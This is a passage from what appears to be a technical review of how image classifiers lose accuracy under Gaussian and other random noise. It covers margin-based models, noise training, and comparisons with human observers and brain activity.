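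The same problem affects Gaussian noise. Suppose one network scores 70%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% at the five severities, and another scores 50%, 45%, 40%, 35% and 30%. Both average 40%, so they have the same corruption error. But the first network's noise threshold is about σ = 0.15, and the second's is 0.08. The second is also three times as accurate as the first under the strongest noise.

The choice of levels also affects the average. Three of the five lie between σ = 0.08 and 0.18, a third of the range, so weak noise counts for more than it would with evenly spaced levels. The highest level is 0.38, where Ford's noise-trained network was still 57% accurate in memory, so its threshold must lie beyond the end of the scale. In Dodge and Karam's preliminary tests, people were highly accurate at 0.39, so ImageNet-C stops before the noise levels at which people begin to fail.

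*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports the average score along with a curve of accuracy against severity. For Gaussian noise, a curve of accuracy against σ is even more informative, because σ does not increase in equal steps from one severity level to the next.

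## Why accuracy falls: the distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides pixel space into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces between regions form its decision boundary. Noise moves an image, and the classifier makes a mistake when the image lands in a region with the wrong label. The drop in accuracy should therefore depend on how far images lie from the boundary and how far the noise carries them towards it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out this relationship for nearly flat boundaries, and Ford and colleagues tested it on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

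### The error rate for a single image

The half-space model assumes that the decision boundary near a correctly classified image is a flat plane and that the classifier gets every point on the far side wrong. The image's margin d, the distance to the nearest misclassified point, is then the perpendicular distance to the plane.

Let u be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the image straight at the plane. Noise σz moves the image towards the plane by

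σ(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + … + uₙzₙ)

The sum in brackets is normal, because it adds up independent normal numbers. Its mean is 0 and its variance is u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ², which equals 1 because u has length 1. The movement towards the plane therefore has standard deviation σ. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the plane and, as with the two known images earlier, cannot cause an error. The image crosses the plane when the perpendicular movement exceeds d, so

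error rate = Φ(−d/σ)

and accuracy is Φ(d/σ). For two known images a distance D apart, d is D/2.

In an example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) is 1%, the image's distance to the decision boundary is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. The same distance determines the error rate at every other noise level.

| σ | Error rate for d = 0.23 |
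|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 41% |

The error rate is negligible while σ is well below half the margin, then rises quickly, and finally approaches 50%.

### Why the boundary can be so close

At σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.54 away from the original. This is about 24 times the margin of 0.23 between the original and the decision boundary, yet 99% of the copies stay on the correct side.

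The boundary cuts off part of the thin shell that contains the noisy copies. A plane that cuts 1% off the surface of a three-dimensional sphere lies 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, such a plane lies only 4% of the way out, because nearly all of the surface is close to the equator.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. According to the 2016 paper, when the boundary is flat or nearly flat, a step in a random direction has to be about √n times the margin to change the label. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

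Random sampling can therefore miss errors very close to an image. If the typical length of the noise stays at L while the number of values, n, grows, σ is L/√n and the error rate is Φ(−d√n/L), which shrinks roughly exponentially with n. With d = 0.23 and L = 5.54, the error rate is 1% for a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1 in 10⁵⁹ for a 224-by-224 image. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves a similar result and describes a case where the effect disappears because typical margins shrink towards zero as the dimension grows.

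The formula extends to noise that is not Gaussian. The movement towards the boundary is a weighted sum of thousands of independent errors, and such sums are usually close to normally distributed even when the individual errors are not. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) prove this under mild conditions in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. This result explains why Rusak and colleagues found Gaussian and uniform noise about equally harmful.

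If the noise is correlated across pixels, σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of u. Two kinds of noise with the same total size can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts. For example, a network whose boundary depends mainly on fine detail should lose more accuracy to fine-grained noise than to smooth, cloudy noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derive bounds for correlated noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*.

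### From one image to the accuracy curve

For a test set of N images with margins d₁ to d_N, the half-space model gives

accuracy(σ) = [Φ(d₁/σ) + Φ(d₂/σ) + … + Φ(d_N/σ)] / N

Images that the classifier gets wrong without noise count as having a negative d, because noise sometimes pushes them back to the correct side.

If every margin doubled, the curve would keep its shape, but the classifier would fall to each accuracy at twice the noise level. The spread of the margins determines the shape. The next table compares two imaginary test sets with the same average margin, 0.3.

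| σ | Every margin 0.3 | Half the margins 0.1, half 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 92.1% |
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.4 | 77.3% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.6% | 64.2% |

When margins vary across images, the images closest to the boundary fail first, so accuracy starts to fall earlier but more gradually than when all margins are equal. The two accuracy curves meet under strong noise because Φ(d/σ) is approximately 0.5 + 0.4d/σ when σ is much larger than the margin d, so the margins affect accuracy only through their average. *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for two-class problems, where small noise acts mainly through the data at the boundary, while very large noise makes the classifier meaningless.

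Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images most likely to change label under noise tended to have neutral colours and an object similar in colour to its background. The most robust images were bright, with strong contrast. Their ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was also much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. Robustness here is how often the label stays the same, so a network that called most noisy images "frog" would appear robust on frogs even if frogs were no easier to see in noise.

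*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves, under assumptions about how the images are distributed, that a classifier needs enough parameters to both fit its training data closely and have a large average margin. For large models, the upper limit on the average margin grows roughly as √(p/(Nn)), where p is the number of parameters and N is now the number of training images. Quadrupling the parameters therefore doubles the limit, though training may not reach it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the average margin of simple networks increased with their width and then levelled off. These networks were only about 50% accurate on clean test images, so the experiments show the trend but are weak evidence about the margins of good classifiers.

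*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) instead treats the network as a black box and derives a bound that should hold with high probability for a given amount of noise. It also plots robustness curves, but for mean squared error, which does not translate directly into classification accuracy.

### Several boundaries at once

With a single flat boundary, accuracy that starts above 50% stays above 50% however much noise is added. Real classifiers fall to 10% or less because they have more than two categories. A noisy image must stay on the correct side of the boundary with every other category, and each additional category adds a boundary that noise can push the image across.

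Suppose an image lies 0.23 from each of two perpendicular boundaries. At σ = 0.4, it has a 72% chance of staying on the correct side of each boundary and a 0.72², or 52%, chance of staying on the correct side of both. The error rate is therefore 48%, compared with 28% for one boundary. The probabilities can be multiplied only because the boundaries are perpendicular, which makes the noise's movement towards one independent of its movement towards the other. Han and colleagues give the general formula for linear classifiers, which accounts for the angles between boundaries. In the networks they examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular. For a linear classifier that treats ten categories symmetrically, accuracy falls towards 10% as the noise grows.

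### Testing the model on real networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They also measured the distance to the nearest mislabelled image they could find, using a search that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the boundary is flat, this distance should be 2.33 times σ.

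Most images lay close to this line. The networks included ordinary and noise-trained ones for both datasets, and a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially, that is, to resist the perturbations that such a search finds. Both kinds of training increased σ and the distance, but noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted.

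The search can miss closer errors, so it gives only an upper limit on the margin. It also stopped at a distance of 1. Each plotted point is the median of 50 images, which hides some of the variation between them. In one example, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The model predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when the search could end at any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

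Fawzi and colleagues tested flatness differently, by searching for the nearest error within m randomly chosen independent directions. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be √(n/m) times the margin. Across four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average distances were within 10% of this prediction, even when the search used only 1% of the dimensions. The search still chose the most harmful combination of the available directions, so these experiments do not directly test ordinary random noise.

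### How much curvature matters

A boundary can look flat and still bend enough to change the error rate. Noise moves a CIFAR-10 image 5.54 sideways at σ = 0.1, and over that distance even a slight bend brings the boundary closer or takes it farther away. If the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R that curves around the image, its distance from the image shrinks by about

nσ²/(2R)

If the boundary is d = 0.23 from the image, a curve toward the image with a radius of 66 is enough to eliminate the margin and raise the error rate from 1% to about 50%. That radius is larger than the distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image, which is 55. A boundary that curves away from the image makes errors rarer, and bends in different directions can cancel out.

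The guarantee that Fawzi and colleagues prove for curved boundaries holds only when the curvature is very small. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers and found them nearly flat except where several categories meet. In one set of slices, the curvature was low enough for the guarantee to cover searches over a thousandth of the dimensions, but the boundary would have to be much flatter for it to cover a single random direction.

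Han and colleagues compared two ways of replacing a curved boundary with a flat one. The simpler method uses only the network's behaviour at the original image. The other averages the network's scores over noisy copies of the image, which includes some of the effect of curvature, and it gave more accurate estimates. Both became less accurate as σ increased. The averaging method worked up to higher noise levels for networks with more robust training, whose scores change more evenly around an image.

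The half-space model fails clearly for an adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested. This network had apparently learned to use a threshold to turn each pixel black or white, so small changes to many pixels had no effect. Gaussian noise makes a few large changes as well as many small ones. With a threshold of 0.5, noise of σ = 0.3 would turn about 5% of black pixels white. The network was 78.2% accurate at this noise level, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, even though adversarial training had made it more robust to small perturbations.

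### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality adds

One result about errors in noise requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let E be the set of all points that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, if μ is below 50%,

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The right-hand side is the margin in the half-space model. A flat boundary thus keeps errors as far as possible from typical noisy images, and any other arrangement with the same error rate has a median distance no greater than that. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

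Ford and colleagues estimated this distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and found that it was already close to the upper limit. Increasing it much would therefore require the networks to make fewer errors in noise. A median distance of 5 at σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

The inequality concerns noisy images and does not guarantee an error near the clean one. Suppose a classifier labels every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point beyond that incorrectly. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie beyond that distance. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, but a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 away. The searches provide the evidence that clean images also have errors close by. The inequality also does not predict how accuracy changes with σ, since it starts from a measured error rate.

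### Noise training and lost information

Noise training can move the boundary farther from the images, but it does not remove all errors. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with noise from the same distribution.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
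| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 85.7% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% |

The paper describes drawing a new σ for each training image, up to a set maximum, so some of these values may be maxima rather than fixed noise levels.

At σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the network labelled almost every noisy training image correctly but missed 22.5% of the noisy test images. It had seen the training photographs many times and could have learned to recognise them individually, so its high training accuracy does not prove that the noise left enough information to name an unfamiliar object. Recognising a familiar image is much easier. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by only 0.1 in every value are 5.54 apart, and the best possible observer would practically never confuse them at σ = 0.15.

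The network classified 77.5% of the test images correctly, so lost information can account for at most the 22.5% it got wrong. The actual share is probably smaller, because even without noise an ordinary network misclassifies about 5% of test images. Too little training data can also produce a large gap between training and test accuracy. In the curve-crossing task of Kindermans and Staats, increasing the training set from about 33,000 images to 66 million raised accuracy on clean test images from 89% to 99%. The network trained on the smaller set had therefore failed to use information that was present in the images.

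On ImageNet, by contrast, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 14.8 points at σ = 0.2 to 11.2 at σ = 0.8, as accuracy fell on both sets. Memorising training images therefore cannot explain the whole decline. Higher noise may destroy some of the information in the images, or the network may be unable to use what remains. Separating these causes would require knowing the best possible accuracy on noisy photographs, which Ford and colleagues did not measure.

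The remaining errors were spread across many images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% over random noise samples. In the half-space model, these images have a margin of 0.31 or less.

In Kindermans and Staats's experiments, a search could find errors close to almost any image for an ordinary network, including images that people would find easy. After training with noise of σ = 0.08, most of the remaining errors were on images where a small change to the curve would change the correct answer. Noise training had apparently made the network's margins depend more on how difficult the task was.

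### What the distance to the boundary leaves unexplained

The half-space model gives the probability of an error but not which wrong label the classifier will choose, so it cannot explain why some networks in the Tübingen experiments labeled nearly every very noisy image a bottle. A linear classifier could not do this once the noise is much stronger than the picture. Each noise pattern z is as likely as its negative, −z, and the two produce opposite rankings of the categories. The category ranked first with z is ranked last with −z, so no category can receive more than half of the answers.

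Curved boundaries could produce the collapse. The total size of the noise is almost the same in every noisy copy, so a curved boundary shifts by nearly the same amount each time. As σ increases, one category's region could eventually contain nearly all of the noisy images. The experiments on flatness concentrated on boundaries close to clean images and did not test this explanation.

The model does not predict the accuracy curve for people either. For a network, a program can search for the nearest error and use the distance to it, the margin, to predict accuracy in noise. Nobody can run the same search on a person's visual system, so we cannot measure a person's margin independently. Choosing margins to fit the formula to people's accuracy would only describe their curve, not explain why it falls where it does.

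## Noise thresholds of people and networks on the same photographs

Jang and colleagues made the fullest comparison of people and networks in Gaussian noise in 2021. They tested both on the same 800 photographs in two kinds of noise, then trained a network on noisy images to see whether it became more like people.

### The experiment

The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had not trained on them. There were 50 from each of 16 categories, eight of animals (such as bear, hare and owl) and eight of objects (such as couch, schooner and teapot). Jang and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale because colour might reveal some categories even in severe noise.

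Twenty people completed two sessions, one for each kind of noise. In each session they saw every photograph once, for 200 milliseconds, and after each one chose one of the 16 categories on a keyboard. The photographs were spread evenly over ten noise levels, and the level of a given photograph varied from person to person. This gave 1,600 answers per level for each kind of noise.

The eight networks, which dated from 2012 to 2015, were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and five members of the VGG family, including VGG-16 and VGG-19. They had been trained on ordinary photographs to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A network's answer was whichever of the 16 categories it assigned the highest probability.

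Jang and colleagues used white Gaussian noise and Fourier phase-scrambled noise, which looks like cloud. To make the phase-scrambled noise, they calculated the average strength of each spatial frequency across the 800 photographs, shifted the wave patterns to random positions, and added them up. The result has the same mixture of broad and fine patterns as photographs, but no objects. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar errors, so averaging over a small block removes little of this noise.

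### Converting the mixture to σ

Jang and colleagues mixed the photograph with the noise instead of adding noise on top:

T = wS + (1 − w)N

Here S is the photograph, N is an image of noise, T is the picture on the screen, and w is the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR). The picture is the clean photograph at w = 1 and only noise at w = 0. The Gaussian noise image had a mean of mid-grey and a standard deviation of one sixth of the range from black to white.

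Lowering w weakens the photograph and strengthens the noise at the same time. The photograph's contrast falls to w times the original, while the noise in the picture has a standard deviation of (1 − w)/6. Dividing the noise by the remaining contrast gives the comparable noise for a full-contrast photograph:

σ = (1 − w)/(6w)

| SSNR (w) | σ in the picture | Comparable σ at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
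| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.17 |

Equal steps in w produce very unequal steps in σ. Lowering w from 0.75 to 0.50 adds about 0.11 to σ, while lowering w from 0.10 to 0.05 more than doubles σ.

### How much noise people and networks tolerated

People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs. Most of the networks then lost accuracy steeply between w = 0.6 and w = 0.4, while people's accuracy changed much less over that range. Jang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each observer's results to find the threshold, the SSNR at which accuracy reached 50%. The average threshold for Gaussian noise was 0.255 for people and 0.535 for the networks.

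At full contrast, these thresholds correspond to a σ of about 0.49 for people and 0.145 for the networks. People therefore tolerated noise with about 3.4 times the σ, or 11 times the variance. The Tübingen experiments gave similar ratios of 3.5 to 6 for uniform noise. On the ImageNet-C scale, the networks' threshold lies between severities 2 and 3, and people's lies beyond severity 5.

Jang and colleagues say that most human answers were still correct at w = 0.2, which conflicts with the higher average threshold of 0.255. The correct category may have been the most common answer without being the majority.

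The networks again gave the same few answers to many noisy images. In Gaussian noise at w = 0.5 and below, they favoured categories such as "hare", "cat" and "couch". People's errors were spread over more categories, although people fairly often mistook one animal for another.

Clipping had almost no effect on the pictures. Black and white each lie three standard deviations from the mean of N, and mixing in a photograph can't by itself push a value past either limit, so fewer than 3 in 1,000 pixel values needed clipping at any SSNR. The converted values therefore describe unclipped noise. Adding noise of σ = 0.49 directly to a full-contrast photograph would push about 30% of mid-grey pixels out of range, and people might have a different threshold for the clipped pictures.

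The conversion also assumes that only the ratio of noise to contrast matters. The photographs had about a quarter of their original contrast at people's threshold and about half at the networks' threshold. As in the Tübingen experiments, low contrast may have caused some of the networks' errors, so the figure of 3.4 is approximate.

### Why the type of noise matters more than the size of the gap

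| | Gaussian noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People's threshold (w) | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks' threshold (w) | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Noise tolerated by people relative to networks | 3.4 times | 1.75 times |

People could recognise objects at a lower SSNR in Gaussian noise than in phase-scrambled noise. Seven of the eight networks showed the opposite pattern.

The networks do especially badly in white noise, which should be the easier kind to overcome because the errors at neighbouring pixels cancel when an observer averages them. Jang and colleagues conclude that the networks failed to combine information over large enough areas. A more general weakness, such as being unused to low contrast, would make the networks do worse than people in both kinds of noise, but would not explain why white noise is especially hard for them.

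The direction of the reversal depends partly on how the experimenters scaled the noise. They did not match the power of the two kinds, and they acknowledge that another method could shift the thresholds. If the phase-scrambled noise had been a third weaker, people's threshold for it would have been about 0.235, and it would have been the easier kind for people too. The last row of the table does not depend on the scaling, because it compares (1 − w)/w between people and networks within one kind of noise, so the strength of the noise image N cancels out. If accuracy depends only on the ratio of noise to contrast, people's advantage was about twice as large in white noise as in phase-scrambled noise, whatever the scaling.

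### Which spatial frequencies people and networks use

A possible explanation is that networks are sensitive to noise at more spatial frequencies than people are. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2023 with critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise in one narrow frequency band at a time. If accuracy falls, the observer was relying on that band.

Subramanian and colleagues used seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, so the highest frequency in a band was twice the lowest. The band centres ranged from 1.75 cycles across the image, for broad patterns, to 112, for the finest grain. The noise had four strengths, from σ = 0.02 to 0.16, and the photographs were grey, at 20% contrast. Fourteen people took the test online with no time limit, each sorting 1,100 photographs into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength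 that lowered accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve across the bands. The width of this curve at half its height is the width of the observer's "channel".

For people, the channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred at 39.6 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found about the same width for letters and striped patterns. The 76 networks had channels 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so they made errors on high- and low-frequency noise that people could ignore.

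The human figure of 1.00 is somewhat uncertain because the fitted curve implies that noise in only two of the seven bands reduced people's accuracy to 50%, which leaves little data to determine a width. Fitting each person separately gave an average of 1.43 octaves. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, repeated the measurement with seven people and 200-millisecond presentations and found about 1.5 octaves. The networks' channels were between 1.5 and 4 times as wide as that.

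A wide channel would do particular harm in white noise, which has most of its power at high frequencies because fine patterns can vary in many more ways than broad ones. By a rough calculation for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a channel 1.5 octaves wide centred at 40 cycles lets in about a quarter of the white noise power. A channel four octaves wide, near the middle of the networks' range, lets in practically all of it. Cloud-like noise has about the same power in every octave, so the narrow channel lets in about a fifth and the wide one about half. Widening the channel therefore multiplies the noise power by about 4 for white noise but only 2.5 for cloud-like noise.

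This agrees with the direction of the results in Jang and colleagues, but the predicted differences are too small. The predicted factors in σ are about 2 and 1.6, while the measured ones were 3.4 and 1.75. The calculation also ignores the extra object detail that a wide channel lets in, which ought to help the network.

That extra detail is the main reason to doubt that a wide channel is a flaw. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks with ideal observers, programs that make the best possible use of the pixels. The networks' channels averaged about two octaves wide. The ideal observers also used all the low frequencies, with a gradual decline towards high ones, so the best strategy was to use a broader range than the networks did. In white noise, the networks' efficiency was about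 7 × 10⁻⁵, meaning that they needed about 14,000 times as much signal energy as the ideal observers, or 120 times as much contrast. Part of this difference probably arises because an ideal observer has information about the possible images, while a network has to recognise photographs it has never seen.

In the study by Subramanian and colleagues, adversarial training made networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations but widened their channels. Among all 76 networks, those with narrower channels relied more on shape than on texture, and channel width accounted for 29% of the variation in this reliance. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not establish that narrowing a channel would make a network more robust.

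Wide channels are also less typical of newer models. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, applied the same method to more than 1,200 models and found that larger models had narrower channels. Models trained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories, had narrower channels than models without this training. One version of BEiT-V2, a vision transformer, matched the human curve. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues extended the trend with model size and predicted that an average model would need about 31 billion parameters to reach a width of one octave. Models with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on 17 sets of altered images, but the correlation between width and accuracy was only moderate (r = −0.4).

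### Pixel size and viewing distance

For a network, an image is a list of numbers, and σ and the number of pixels describe the noise completely. A person sees a picture of some physical size from some distance, and both affect how strong the noise is. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, measure the strength of white noise by its power spectral density, which is

(noise contrast)² × area of one noise square

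where the area is in square degrees of the visual field. Noise contrast is the standard deviation of the brightness divided by the mean brightness. A noise square is usually one pixel, but some experiments enlarge each pixel into a block.

*Why use noise?* gives the rule, and *Grouping in object recognition*, a study of letter recognition, provides a numerical example. Its noise had a contrast of 0.15, and each noise square was 0.041 degrees wide from 100 cm, so the density was 0.15² × 0.041², or about 0.00004 square degrees. At 50 cm, each square would look twice as wide and cover four times the area, so the density would be four times as high.

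Moving closer also enlarges the object by the same amount, so the ratio of signal to noise does not change. An ideal observer would do equally well at any distance, but people's performance varies because the eye cannot resolve very fine detail and because people use different frequencies for large and small objects. But the effect is often modest. In the letter experiments that Pelli and Farell describe, people's efficiency varied only about fivefold while letter size varied 600-fold.

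Noise becomes stronger when the noise squares grow but the object does not. If an experimenter generates noise at 112 by 112 pixels and displays it at the same size as a 224-by-224 photograph, each noise square covers four times the area. The density is then four times as high, as if σ had doubled. Two studies can therefore report the same σ but show people noise of very different strength.

Yancy and colleagues showed people photographs 3, 6 and 12 degrees wide and found that the centre of people's channel changed with size as it does for letters. If the rule for letters applies exactly, making a photograph look four times as wide raises the channel's centre frequency by a factor of about 1.6 in cycles per image, which corresponds to finer detail within the photograph. The human centre frequency of 39.6 cycles therefore applies only to the size at which people saw the pictures.

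### Training VGG-19 on noisy images

Jang and colleagues next tested whether training could remove the networks' weakness. They chose VGG-19, which did well compared with much deeper networks and was quick to train. They took the version already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 20,800 photographs from the 16 categories. None of these photographs appeared in the test, which avoids the main problem with the Tübingen training experiments.

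In the first trials, every noisy training image had the same SSNR. Training at a lower SSNR let the network tolerate more noise, but it kept its accuracy on clean photographs only if it was also trained on clean ones. Mixing clean images with images at w = 0.2 gave the best results, but at w = 0.1 the task became too hard and the network learned less.

The version of VGG-19 compared with people was trained on clean photographs and on photographs with Gaussian or phase-scrambled noise, at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. It had lower thresholds than all 20 people and all eight original networks in both kinds of noise. Like people, it did better in Gaussian noise than in phase-scrambled noise. The original networks' difficulty with Gaussian noise therefore came from their training rather than from the design of VGG-19.

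People had not practised before the test, while the network had been trained on thousands of noisy examples. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) found no significant difference between people and networks once people had practised too.

Training on noise helps more when the noise is strong. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on the same 16 categories with several kinds of distortion. Training on strong Gaussian or uniform noise greatly improved robustness to noise and slightly improved robustness to blur. Training on blur improved both. Artificial snow, fog and rain gave much smaller gains, but so did mild noise, which suggests that the weather effects helped less because they were too weak rather than because they were the wrong kind of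 distortion.

### Predicting which photographs people find difficult

A network can match people's average accuracy and still fail on different photographs. To compare individual photographs, Jang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 new people. Each photograph began as pure Gaussian noise, and w rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. Participants pressed a key when they felt able to name the object, then gave their answer. They earned more money for correct answers when the picture was noisier, which gave them a reason to respond early but not to guess wildly.

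People were right 90.3% of the time. Their threshold for each photograph was the average w at which they stopped the sequence and answered correctly. This slightly overstates the signal they needed, because the picture kept getting clearer while they decided. For the networks, the threshold was the w at which they correctly labelled 90% of a photograph's noisy copies, with 50 noise samples at each level.

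| Comparison | Correlation of thresholds |
|---|---|
| People and VGG-19 trained only on clean images | 0.24 |
| People and noise-trained VGG-19 | 0.53 |
| Two groups of ten people | 0.94 |

The clean-trained network had received the same amount of extra training on the 16 categories, so the improvement came from the noise. The clean-trained network predicted about 6% of the variation in people's thresholds across photographs (the squared correlation), the noise-trained network 28%, and another group of people 88%. Noise training therefore moved VGG-19 closer to people, but it still did not predict most of the variation that another group of people did.

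The value of 0.94 comes from comparing averages over ten people. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so two single people would agree less. The network correlations leave out about 80 of the 800 photographs, either because a network failed to recognise them reliably without noise or because they belonged to the category it tended to choose for pure noise. That category was "bison" for the clean-trained network and "hare" for the noise-trained one. Parde and colleagues later found the same ranking with several training methods. Every network trained on degraded images had thresholds closer to people's than standard networks did, and noise-trained networks were closest.

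Participants also painted over the parts of each picture that had helped them recognise it. Jang and colleagues compared these areas with relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The maps for both versions of VGG-19 matched the painted areas well on nearly clean images (w of 0.8 or more), but only the noise-trained version's maps did so in heavy noise. This evidence is less direct than the thresholds, and Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, notes that several researchers have questioned whether such maps correctly identify what a network used.

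### Where in the network the noise disappears

VGG-19 processes an image in 19 successive layers. To find where training had made a difference, Jang and colleagues compared each layer's responses to a clean photograph with its responses to the same photograph in noise. The correlation between the two sets of responses rises as w goes from 0 to 1. For each layer, the researchers recorded the w at which the correlation reached 0.5, so a lower value means that noise disturbs the layer less.

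The clean-trained and noise-trained networks were similar in the first three layers and diverged from the fourth. In the clean-trained network, the threshold for Gaussian noise rose by about 0.008 per layer, so the disturbance grew as it passed through the network. In the noise-trained network, it fell by about 0.017 per layer. For phase-scrambled noise, the threshold rose by 0.012 per layer in the clean-trained network and stayed nearly constant in the noise-trained one.

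Noise training hardly changed the first layer's weights but did change those of the next 16 layers. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the first layer learns to blur the image and the later layers stay the same. Later layers combine information from larger and larger areas, so they have more opportunity to cancel errors that are independent from pixel to pixel. Cloud-like noise is correlated over large areas, so the same process removes much less of it.

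A response that resists noise is useful only if it still distinguishes the objects. To check whether the responses did, Jang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's responses to clean photographs and tested it on responses to noisy ones. The difference between the two networks again grew in the middle and later layers.

In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, people in a brain scanner viewed photographs with band-limited noise. The frequency band that mattered for identifying the scene from brain activity stayed about two octaves wide along the ventral stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects, but tolerance of noise increased steadily. If the band is already set in the first area, later areas must become more tolerant of noise without narrowing the band, as the later layers of VGG-19 seem to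 do.

### Comparing the network with brain activity

Jang and colleagues also scanned people while they looked at 16 photographs, each shown clean, in Gaussian noise and in phase-scrambled noise, with both kinds of noise at w = 0.4. Participants reported whether each picture showed an animal or an object and were right at least 95% of the time in every condition. The results come from eight people, after the researchers excluded three others whose scans were unreliable.

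A classifier trained on brain activity for clean photographs then predicted the category of noisy ones. In the early visual areas, it was most accurate for clean photographs, less accurate for those in Gaussian noise, and least accurate for those in phase-scrambled noise. In the three higher areas, Gaussian noise did not significantly reduce accuracy, and phase-scrambled noise reduced it significantly more than Gaussian noise did in two of them. The order of difficulty in brain activity therefore matched the order in people's answers.

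To compare brains with networks, Jang and colleagues calculated how similar the responses to each pair of the 48 pictures were in each brain area and each network layer. The more a layer and a brain area respond similarly to the same pairs, the better they agree. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained VGG-19 agreed with the brain better than the clean-trained one.

The choice of w = 0.4 probably contributed to this result. It is above people's thresholds (0.255 and 0.315), so they could still recognise most of the pictures, but below the average thresholds of standard networks (0.535 and 0.446). A network that fails to recognise objects in noise is unlikely to represent their similarities as the brain does. The experiment therefore confirms that the noise-trained network is the better model of human vision at this noise level, but it does not test whether two networks that recognise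 the objects equally well could differ in their agreement with the brain.

### Vehicles in bad weather

Jang and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with equal numbers of clean images, images in Gaussian noise and images in phase-scrambled noise. The noise training helped with salt-and-pepper noise, as described in the section on the Tübingen experiments, and slightly improved recognition of eight kinds of vehicle in real rain, snow or fog.

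Researchers collected 204 photographs of vehicles from the internet, 102 in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions, and three people rated how noisy the pictures looked. The noise-trained and standard networks were equally accurate in clear conditions. The noise-trained network did better in bad weather, and its advantage was significant on the pictures that the raters had judged to have moderate or strong noise.

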